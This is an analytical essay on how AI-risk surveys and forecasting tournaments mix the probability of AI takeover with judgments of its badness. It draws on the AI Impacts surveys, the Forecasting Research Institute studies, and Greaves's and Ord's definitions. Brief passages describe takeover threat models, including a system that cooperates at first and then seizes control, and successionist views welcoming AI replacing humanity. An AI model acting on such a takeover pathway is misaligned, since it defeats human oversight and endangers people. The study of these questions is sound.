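# Survey and forecast questions that mix the probability of AI takeover with its badness

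## How one answer can combine how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be

To find out how dangerous people think artificial intelligence is, researchers often ask for the percentage chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, an "existential catastrophe", or "doom". A person's probability that AI ends in disaster is informally called their p(doom), though there is no agreed definition of disaster. All of these questions require people to forecast what will happen and judge whether it would be bad, and people who agree on the forecast can disagree completely on the judgment.

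Take two people who both answer "6%" to the question "how likely is an extremely bad outcome from AI?" The first puts 60% on AI systems taking control of the world from humans, but thinks only 10% of such takeovers would be extremely bad. The second puts 8% on takeover and thinks 75% of takeovers would be extremely bad. Suppose for the moment that neither sees any other route to an extremely bad outcome. Then both have multiplied two numbers:

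P(bad outcome through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(bad | takeover)

The vertical bar means "given that". The product is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 for the first person and 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06 for the second.

Nobody who sees only the 6% can work back to the factors, because one equation does not fix two unknowns. A 12% chance of takeover fits if half of takeovers would be extremely bad, and so does a 100% chance if 6% of them would be. The answer does at least set a floor: P(bad | takeover) cannot exceed 1, so takeover cannot be less likely than 6%. But even the floor disappears once other routes to disaster come back in, since the full sum is

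P(bad outcome) = P(takeover) × P(bad | takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(bad | no takeover)

A third person might rule out takeover entirely, see a 6% chance that someone uses AI to design a catastrophic pathogen, and give the same answer as the other two.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the first person's answer falls to 3% next year, they may have halved their probability of takeover, or they may now think a takeover is half as likely to go badly. A government deciding whether to prepare for a loss of control would want to know which estimate had changed.

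"How likely is an extremely bad outcome?" is an evaluative question, because the answer depends on judging an outcome good or bad. The obvious remedy is to ask an event question, which describes the outcome without value words, such as "fewer than 5,000 humans alive".

### Extinction, takeover, disempowerment and displacement

An event question needs an event, and discussions of AI risk slide easily between four of them.

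| Outcome | What happens | How it could happen without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain alive | A pathogen kills everyone while human governments still run the world |
| AI takeover | AI systems gain decisive control over the world and humans can no longer take it back, whether or not people die | An AI system seizes decisive control to prevent a war, then leaves people to run their own affairs |
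| Disempowerment | Humans lose the ability to steer their own future (surveys often add "severe" and "permanent") | A small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else for good |
| Displacement | AI replaces humans as the main force that determines the future, with nothing implied about whether this is good or bad | People hand most decisions to AI systems but keep a working power to take them back |

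Two of the cases need a caveat. Extinction always ends human influence, but it does not require living people to lose control first. The case of takeover without disempowerment is more contestable, because the philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines takeover as AI systems seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. Yet Bales also grants that power over others does not always disempower them, and borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent. An AI system that could overrule everyone but never does is a harder case. Some political philosophers hold that the ability to interfere illegitimately amounts to domination even if it is never used. Two respondents picturing the same future could therefore disagree about whether such a system disempowers people.

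Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming social connections. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation, though someone could live comfortably and hardly notice. Bales mostly sets aside whether any of these is undesirable, and leaves open that some cases might be desirable, since a cruel dictator losing control over a society differs from a democracy losing it.

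AI takeover could happen gradually. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a range of pathways, from a single system that cooperates at first and then carries out a hostile takeover, to people gradually ceding control as AI systems replace them across economic, political and social functions. This gradual displacement becomes takeover, in the sense used here, only once people can no longer reverse it, and they might pass that point without noticing.

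The chance that an AI takeover would cause human extinction must itself be forecast. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which describes itself as low-effort and speculative, expects a takeover by misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want) to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction unlikely. It adds that moving from a 10% to a 90% chance of extinction given such a takeover probably should not change what most people do about the risk. That move would still change their survey answers a great deal, since someone who gives takeover a 20% chance would report a 2% risk of extinction through takeover if they used the 10% figure and an 18% risk if they used the 90% figure.

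### Value judgments inside "existential catastrophe"

Philosophers have tried to define the worst outcomes more carefully, and the best-known definitions include a value judgment by design. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it in 2013 as a risk that could bring an early end to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently ruin most of its potential for "desirable future development" (quoted in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*). The word "desirable" makes this a value judgment, because two people can agree on every physical detail of a future run by AI systems and still disagree about whether it is desirable.

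Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition has no word as openly evaluative as "desirable", but Ord explains that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He sorts those futures into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". An observer could identify the first two without any ethical theory, but would need one to identify the dystopia.

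Could "potential" have a purely factual meaning? Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries the idea that it means the value of the best future still possible, and finds that this fails (and it mentions value anyway). Imagine a global dictatorship that is almost certain to last until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still possible, so potential in this sense has hardly fallen, although the dictatorship is exactly the sort of event the concept ought to cover. To get the case right one has to weigh futures by their probability, and Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, comes to the same thing as expected value: the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, and summed. One of Greaves's candidate definitions, slightly simplified, counts an event C as an existential catastrophe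 if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] its expected value, X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α a large fraction. In words, the event must destroy a large share of the value that extinction would destroy. (Greaves leans towards a variant based on what C would cause, as opposed to what learning of C would indicate. The comparison with extinction stays the same.)

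The choice of α can greatly change a respondent's answer. Greaves suggests 90% but regards 50% as reasonable too. Consider a respondent who gives AI takeover a 60% chance, sees no other danger, and thinks any takeover would destroy 70% of the value that extinction would. This respondent should answer 60% if α is 50%, because takeover then counts as an existential catastrophe, but zero if α is 90%, because it then does not. The answer depends just as much on V, which the formula does not define. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who also define existential catastrophe by expected value, write that "value" refers simply to whatever we care about and want in the world.

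Both of the original definitions also allow for successors to humanity. Ord writes that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word "humanity" should include them. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" can also include successors, and he says that humanity evolving or modifying itself into another species need not be a catastrophe. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a "Problem of Good Extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* disappears by turning into something better. So a person could expect AI systems to replace every living human, regard those systems as worthy heirs, and honestly report a low existential risk under Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

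*Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out and accepts a stranger consequence of Ord's definition, which concerns the potential of humanity and its descendants. If unrelated moral agents, such as aliens, later made good use of the part of the universe humanity would have filled, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all.

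Greaves considers replacing such definitions with purely descriptive ones and is unconvinced. People with different values would then agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, instead of disagreeing about which events qualify and agreeing on the badness. Greaves sees no clear advantage for discussion either way. For a survey, though, a descriptive definition is clearly better, because a second question can then ask how bad the event would be. If respondents each apply their own standard for what qualifies, their disagreement about badness affects the percentages they give but can't be measured separately.

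### Bad for humans, bad overall, and not sure

"Bad" also leaves open whose interests count. Greaves distinguishes a partial point of view, with special concern for humans, from an impartial one. Greaves argues that if AI replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, that need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view, provided the replacement had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Even AI systems that felt nothing might avoid catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives, though in either case the people who died to make room would have lost everything.

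The two standards can also differ in the other direction. Suppose AI systems leave people the Solar System, where they live well until the Sun can no longer support them, and fill the rest of the reachable universe with machinery that experiences nothing. Most people alive today would probably call that a fine result for humans, but someone who counts the good lives that could have existed elsewhere would call it an enormous loss. If a survey question mentions an "extremely bad outcome" without specifying for whom, the answers will reflect both standards.

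Some people, usually called successionists, think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, at least if it is the right kind of AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports on an invite-only symposium they held in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor". The computer scientist Richard Sutton is probably the best-known researcher with such views. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

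A successionist who is sure that replacement would be fine differs from a person who doesn't know whether it would be. Suppose three people each give a 60% chance to the same future, in which humanity dwindles away peacefully and AI systems carry on. The first is certain this would be extremely bad and answers 60%. The second is certain it would not be and answers zero. The third thinks it equally likely to be extremely bad or not, and would answer 30% if they multiplied the two probabilities. But they may well not multiply them. A cautious person might leave out any outcome they cannot confidently call extremely bad, and so answer zero, as the successionist does.

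Some of this uncertainty is about facts. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that much depends on whether AI successors would be conscious, and that a universe that lost consciousness forever might be "a total loss". Other uncertainty is about values, including whether extinction would be very bad. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books quotes Ord's admission that when he was younger he sometimes took comfort in the thought that perhaps humanity's destruction "would not be bad at all". Greaves lists several positions on which extinction may not be very bad, including some views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. She concedes that definitions that use extinction as a benchmark identify very bad events only if extinction is itself very bad.

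This makes the 10% in the opening example harder to interpret. The first respondent might be forecasting that AI systems would treat people kindly in nine takeovers out of ten. Or they might expect every takeover to go the same way and give a 10% chance to the moral view that this outcome is bad. Better evidence about how AI systems behave could greatly change the first kind of 10% without changing the second. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, treats the dispute over whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor as a disagreement about both forecasts and evaluations.

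### One question that asks two things

Survey methodologists call a question double-barrelled if it asks two things but allows only one answer. For example, an employee with good pay and terrible hours can't accurately answer "Are you satisfied with your pay and your working hours?" In *Double Barreled Questions* (2020), Natalja Menold reports two randomized experiments that compared such questions with revised versions that kept only one of the two elements. Average answers differed between the versions, and so did the results of the statistical models Menold fitted to them. Menold concludes that respondents may attend to one element and disregard the other, which can make the answers a poor measure of what the researcher wanted to know. Not every study of double-barrelled questions has found a general loss of quality.

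Questions about AI risk are unusual because an adjective can add the second question without an "and", as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" does in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers. Unlike the employee, a careful respondent can also answer accurately, by giving the probability that something happens and is extremely bad. The problem is respondents who consider only one part. The first person in the opening example would answer 6% after weighing both. They would answer 60% if they took "extremely bad outcome" as a polite way of saying "AI takeover", and 2% if they took it to mean only extinction and thought one takeover in thirty would kill everyone.

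## The AI Impacts surveys: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually quote the surveys' median estimate of a 5% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI will be "extremely bad".

For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. Of those it reached, about 15% (2,778 people) responded. The invitation did not mention risk, so worried researchers had little reason to sign up in unusual numbers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace adds that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or something similar as everyone else. So the sample is probably decent for a survey of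 this kind, but it is harder to say what the 5% refers to.

### Five options that add up to 100%

The question asks how positive or negative researchers expect the "overall impact" of HLMI to be "on humanity, in the long run". HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide 100% among five kinds of impact, according to how probable they find each. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full wording and the average answers from 2022.

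| Kind of impact | An invented answer | Average answer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 30% | 24% |
| On balance good | 35% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 6% | 14% |

(The averages add up to 99% because of rounding.)

Suppose the invented answer comes from the first person in the previous section's opening example, who gives AI takeover a 60% chance and thinks a tenth of takeovers would be extremely bad. The resulting 6% goes in the bottom row. The other 54% is spread somewhere among the four rows above, mixed with futures in which people stay in charge. Somebody who puts 100% in the top row might expect AI systems to seize control and govern extremely well, or might expect AI to remain a tool that people control and use to cure diseases. The five rows therefore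 show how good or bad a respondent expects the future to be in more detail than a single p(doom) would, but no row corresponds to a particular event, such as AI takeover.

The question also tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 20% chance of being extremely bad if it does, should therefore answer 20%, even though they see only a 10% chance that HLMI will arrive and turn out extremely badly. Anyone who quotes the survey as "researchers give a 5% chance of disaster" leaves out this assumption.

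An earlier expert poll also asked how good or bad the outcome would be. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that developing superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The bottom two rows of the 2022 averages add up to 31%, almost the same.

### The results from 2016 to 2024

In 2016 the median answer was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad". In 2022 the median for "extremely good" was down to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" was still 5%. But according to AI Impacts, the share of researchers who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% to 9% between the two surveys. This rise didn't change the median, which depends only on the middle answers.

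In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave 524 machine-learning researchers the same five options and got a median of only 2% for "extremely bad". Those researchers had published at the same two conferences that AI Impacts recruited from in 2022, so the choice of venues is unlikely to explain the difference.

The 2023 survey recruited from six venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more from 48% to 38%. Researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the rest, so the wider recruitment probably does not explain the fall. Researchers may have come to think disaster less likely, or they may have expected much the same events but thought them less bad, and the answers are consistent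 with both explanations.

Many individual researchers were unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance.

The most recent survey, the 2024 edition, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts summarises the results in the report's title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Grace says the surveys have used almost identical questions every year, which makes it easier to compare results over time but also repeats the ambiguities in the wording.

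### Why Grace added questions about extinction

The 2016 survey left it unclear how bad an outcome had to be for researchers to count it as "extremely bad". The question gives human extinction as an example but sets no lower limit. One respondent might include a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, and another a century of mass unemployment. If many had such lesser disasters in mind, the 5% would overstate the probability they gave to outcomes like human extinction.

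To check, Grace added two questions in 2022 and a third in 2023. All three begin "What probability do you put on", followed by a cause and its result, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one of them, chosen at random, near the end of the survey. Everyone also got the five-option question.

| Cause named | Time limit | Median and mean, 2022 | Median and mean, 2023 | Answered 10% or more, 2023 |
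|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | New in 2023 | 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

The 100-year question got slightly lower answers than the same question without a time limit, as it should. But in both years, the question about loss of control got higher answers than the question about AI advances in general. Nobody can consistently give loss of control the higher probability, because any extinction caused by human inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. AI advances could also lead to extinction in other ways, for instance if terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

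Different people answered each question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The researchers who got the loss-of-control question may just have happened to be more worried, and the published figures allow a rough test of this. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 answered the loss-of-control question. The gap between their means was 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, but only about 150 people answered each question, so it could more easily be due to chance.

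The difference between the medians of 5% and 10% is smaller than it looks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that almost nobody answers 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%. Mowshowitz puts the "real" median nearer 8%. A headline about the median risk doubling to 10% could therefore reflect a change of mind by a few researchers in every hundred. Anyone reporting such a change should also name the question, because the loss-of-control median has been 10% since 2022.

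Naming loss of control might raise the answers for several reasons. Mowshowitz suggests the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more probable than a general statement that includes it. Respondents may also not have been thinking about losing control until the question mentioned it. Or some may have answered only half of the question, a mistake that is easy to make with a double-barrelled question. If a researcher thinks humans have a 30% chance of losing control of AI, and that this would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment one time in three, the correct answer is 10%. But a researcher in a hurry might consider only the loss of control and write 30%. The survey provides no way to tell which of the three explanations is right.

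The wording of other questions does seem to affect these researchers' answers. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For machines able to do every occupation, which sounds like much the same achievement, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues say that, if both questions describe the same event, the 69-year difference would seem to be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a difference in wording that should not matter. The gap of three percentage points is modest by comparison.

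### Did "extremely bad" mean extinction or disempowerment?

The medians for the new questions were 5% and 10%, close to the 5% for "extremely bad". In 2023 Grace guessed from this that much of the probability in the bottom row referred to disasters on the level of human extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the match "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes researchers imagined involved extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

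The probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was no higher than their answers to the explicit questions about extinction and disempowerment. If they had also been counting lesser disasters as "extremely bad", it should have been well above those answers, so the comparison reduces the doubt that prompted it.

But the medians can match even when individual researchers answer the two questions differently. Five researchers could give "extremely bad" probabilities of 0%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, then, in the same order, answer 40%, 20%, 5%, 2% and 0% when asked about extinction or disempowerment. Both medians would be 5%, though only the third researcher would have given the same answer twice.

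In the 2023 survey, some respondents gave answers that did not match. Of everyone who took the survey, 38% gave "extremely bad" a probability of 10% or more, and 47% of those who got the general extinction-or-disempowerment question answered 10% or more to that. So at least 9% of people must have given extinction or disempowerment 10% or more while giving "extremely bad" less than 10%. Sampling error could change the 9% by a couple of points. The true share could also be much larger, because the 9% assumes that everyone in the 38% would also give extinction or disempowerment 10% or more. The same subtraction for the loss-of-control question gives at least 13%.

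The means are harder to reconcile with the authors' inference than the medians are. In 2022 they were close, at 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general explicit question, so Grace's guess was reasonable when she made it. A year later the mean for "extremely bad" had dropped to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment had edged up to 16.2%. Two descriptions of the same disasters should have moved together. (The 2022 figure of 15.7% comes from only 149 people and could easily be off by two points, but that is too little to account for a gap of seven points in 2023.)

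A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested why people might rate extinction or disempowerment as more likely than an extremely bad outcome. The answers seem consistent, the commenter wrote, "if we assume that some people believe that severe disempowerment is good". The commenter then withdrew the comment, having misread which questions Mowshowitz was comparing. This explanation can't account for differences among the three explicit questions, since none of them asks whether disempowerment would be bad, but it could explain part of the difference between those questions and the five-option one. A researcher who gives permanent human disempowerment a 15% chance, and thinks most versions of it would be fine, should answer about 15% to the explicit question and put much less in the bottom row of the five-option question.

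There are also more mundane explanations. Assuming that HLMI will exist rules out futures in which weaker AI ends humanity before anyone builds it. A researcher who mainly fears an AI-designed pathogen in the next few years could therefore give the explicit question a higher number without contradiction. The answer formats also differ. Someone who has to spread 100% over five rows, four of them less than extremely bad, may leave less for the last row than they would give if asked for a single probability. Some respondents may also have been careless. Attitudes to disempowerment probably wouldn't change much in a year, so they are unlikely to be the main reason the gap between the means grew from under two points to seven.

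Comparing each respondent's own answers would reveal more, and this is possible because nearly everyone answered both the five-option question and one of the explicit questions. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised data public, so if the files keep each person's answers together, anyone can subtract one answer from the other. Respondents who gave a much higher probability to "extremely bad" than to extinction or disempowerment must have other disasters in mind. Those with the opposite pattern include any who think disempowerment would not be so bad, as well as people who answered carelessly or were worried about weaker AI. Identifying the people who don't mind disempowerment would require another question, such as "how bad would that be?"

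A researcher could answer 5% to both questions with two entirely different futures in mind. They might give a 5% chance to AI systems peacefully taking over from humanity, which they would approve of. They might give another 5% to a war fought with AI weapons that kills most people but leaves the survivors free to rebuild.

Grace has since become more explicit about the uncertainty. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists among the survey's main limitations that it is "not entirely clear" what sort of extremely bad outcomes the researchers imagine. It also mentions some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a low share of the probability. Some respondents described other risks when asked for comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. Grace warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. The 2024 preprint encourages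 this shortening by presenting all three explicit questions under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

### What counts as "severe"

The explicit questions come much closer to describing an event than "extremely bad" does. Extinction is clearly an event. "Disempowerment" is vaguer but mostly factual, and "permanent" is factual too, though nobody could confirm it for a very long time. Most of the judgment respondents still have to make is about what counts as "severe".

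Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 2% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that AI systems will permanently take over all important decisions while people live in comfort, an outcome Bales would call disenfranchisement. One researcher thinks that permanently losing control is severe however pleasant life is, and answers 32%. The other doesn't consider it severe if people are comfortable, and answers 2%.

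The word "similarly" makes the disagreement more likely, because respondents have to compare disempowerment with extinction. If "severe" refers to lost power, the comparison is fairly easy, since disempowerment that leaves living people with no say in anything is as severe as extinction. If it refers to harm, respondents have to judge how bad it is to live under AI rule and how bad it is for humanity to end. A successionist should count a peaceful handover to AI systems and report a high probability if they read "severe" as a measure of lost power, but can leave the handover out if they read it as a measure of harm.

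It is also unclear whose power matters. If a small group of people used AI to rule everyone else permanently, most of humanity would be disempowered, but "the human species" would still, in a sense, be in charge. A respondent worried mainly about dictators could reasonably include or exclude this case. The loss-of-control question largely avoids the problem, since the dictators would still control their AI systems.

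Grace went beyond extinction because she wanted to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people remain alive. That is a sensible aim for studying risk, but it means the survey cannot distinguish between three outcomes it might have measured separately: everyone dying, people losing control and suffering for it, and people losing control and living well.

### Bad "on humanity"

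The previous section distinguished what is bad for humans from what is bad overall. The five-option question asks about the impact "on humanity", which seems to mean the former. Read literally, this wording excludes any good that AI successors might do or enjoy for themselves.

A successionist can appear pessimistic in this survey while welcoming the future they expect. For example, a researcher might give a 60% chance to a future in which AI systems replace humans and every human eventually dies, and find this prospect wonderful because the AI systems would lead richer lives than people ever did. The impact on humanity would still be extinction, which the question gives as an example of "extremely bad". An honest, literal answer would therefore put at least 60% in the bottom row, placing this researcher among the most pessimistic respondents.

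Another successionist with the same forecast might put the 60% in the top row. Some people, like Ord, use "humanity" to include new kinds of moral agents that we create. In that sense, humanity survives and flourishes in this researcher's forecast. The question's examples make this reading less natural, since "human flourishing" and "human extinction" both sound like references to people. But a respondent who does not accept that extinction would be extremely bad has to decide, without instructions, whether to follow the example or their own values.

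A future in which AI displaces humans without killing them is easier to reconcile with the lower risk figures. If AI systems run the world and people live long, comfortable lives with little to decide, a successionist can call the impact on humanity "on balance good" under either reading. Someone who values human control above comfort would rate the same future "extremely bad".

The phrases "overall impact" and "in the long run" also raise a disputed question in population ethics. Suppose AI brings two centuries of health and plenty, after which people stop having children and humanity dies out. To judge whether the overall impact on humanity is good or bad, a respondent has to weigh the good lives people had against the absence of later generations. Respondents can't be expected to settle that question in a survey that takes about fifteen minutes.

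### Concern could mean likely or disastrous

Another question in the 2023 survey showed the same problem more clearly. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern, from none to extreme, each of eleven possible AI-related developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The next highest were the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%).

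More researchers were concerned about deepfakes than about engineered viruses, though presumably few of them think deepfakes are deadlier. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario might cause concern because it is "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both", and say that their results give no way to separate the two.

One of the eleven scenarios comes close to describing AI takeover, in which AI systems with "the wrong goals" become very powerful and people lose some of their say in decisions. It ranked near the bottom for extreme concern. Respondents may have thought it unlikely within thirty years, or quite likely but not very harmful, since having less say in decisions could be anything from convenient to catastrophic. "Wrong goals" is also a value judgment, so someone who expects AI systems to take over with the right goals has no scenario to choose.

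The authors' admission applies almost as much to the "extremely bad" row. Respondents give a probability there, which looks more precise than a level of concern, but they first have to decide which futures are bad enough to count.

### Criticism of the wording, and other uses of the question

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question about extinction or disempowerment. It also reported the view that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. The objection about framing deserves an answer even from people who take extinction seriously, because mentioning an outcome in a question can make it seem more plausible.

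Grace's *FAQ*, which does not name the magazine, gives several replies about wording. The team tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. Half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Four differently worded questions (the five-option one and the three explicit ones) all produced medians of 5% or 10%, and Grace takes this as a sign that the result is robust. Grace also doubts that people who write 5% mean something far smaller. That worry comes from an experiment in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers enormously.

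The claim of robustness is partly fair, since changing the cause or adding a time limit moved the answers only a little. But all three explicit questions use the same phrase about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so comparing them can't show how that phrase affects the answers. None of them asks about extinction or disempowerment alone. If Grace had asked a random third of respondents about extinction only, the difference would have shown how much of the 5% depends on disempowerment, and therefore on what people consider severe.

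Other researchers have reused the question, sometimes with changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The study added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and had people choose from ranges instead of typing a number. It lists both changes among the likely reasons for the difference, along with the two years of AI progress between the surveys and the fact that the audience had chosen to attend.

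The word "unimpeded" can change what people are forecasting. A person might see a 50% chance of extinction or disempowerment if nobody slows AI down, but an 80% chance that governments will intervene and remove the danger. Their overall probability would be only 10%, so they could honestly answer 10% to the AI Impacts question and 50% to the Harvard one. Because the wording, answer format, audience and date all differed between the two surveys, the study cannot show how much "unimpeded" affected the answers.

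Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Kauk cautions that the answers are not independent judgments, because they probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

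## The Forecasting Research Institute's studies: catastrophe defined by population and output

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid value-laden words by asking about deaths and economic output. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on AI and other global threats exchanged forecasts and arguments with superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

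The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), isn't sure that anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity but took decades to do it.

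| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

(The first two rows give the answers of AI experts. The last two, from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cover experts in all fields.)

A successionist who expected and welcomed human extinction from AI this century would still have to give it a high probability in these studies. So the eightfold gap between the two groups on AI extinction can't come from disagreement about whether extinction would be bad. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their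 best arguments.

However, these thresholds measure only deaths, so AI systems taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction.

### "Existential catastrophe" without the dystopia

In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for the study, which they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI extinction by 2100 a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the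 organisers chose people for their disagreement, the medians describe these 22 participants and not superforecasters or safety researchers in general.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Either of two events would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. For at least a million years without a break, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million.

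One trillion dollars is roughly 1% of current world output. One sceptic lowered their forecast after working out that such a collapse would imply the death of at least 85% of people. But the output test can count a disaster that the population test would miss. In a call, a concerned participant with the alias Wesley pointed out that more than 1 million hunter-gatherers in Papua New Guinea might survive and the disaster would still meet the definition, because they would produce so little.

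The institute kept two of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe and dropped the third, unrecoverable dystopia. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes of extinction, also includes such a dystopia within existential risk. In the comments under its summary of the study, the institute explains that it had wanted to stay closer to Ord. After interviews with experts, it could not find satisfactory resolution criteria, the rules for later marking a forecast true or false, for "unrecoverable dystopia" and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

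If "potential" means expected value, as Greaves argues, nobody can mark the question true or false without first deciding what is valuable. Greaves also points out that humanity is bound to go extinct eventually, which is a problem for anyone who equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. The 2100 deadline deals with this problem.

Deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe still requires judgment. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers, all employees of the project's funder, believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. This covers a terrorist who designs a virus with an obedient AI system as well as an AI system that attacks humanity by itself. Blake, one of the sceptics, expected AI to become so widespread that it would probably play a major part in almost any disaster other than an asteroid strike. We therefore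 can't tell how much of each forecast is the probability of AI takeover without knowing how the participant divided the risk between misuse and loss of control.

The institute also doesn't count it as an existential catastrophe if every human chooses to become digital, even though biological humans would no longer exist. This exempts one future that a successionist might welcome, but not others. For example, people might fall in love with their AI companions, stop having children, and happily leave the world to machines they regard as their heirs. Under the institute's rules this would be extinction, and the panel would only have to decide whether AI caused it.

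### What the two groups expected by 2100

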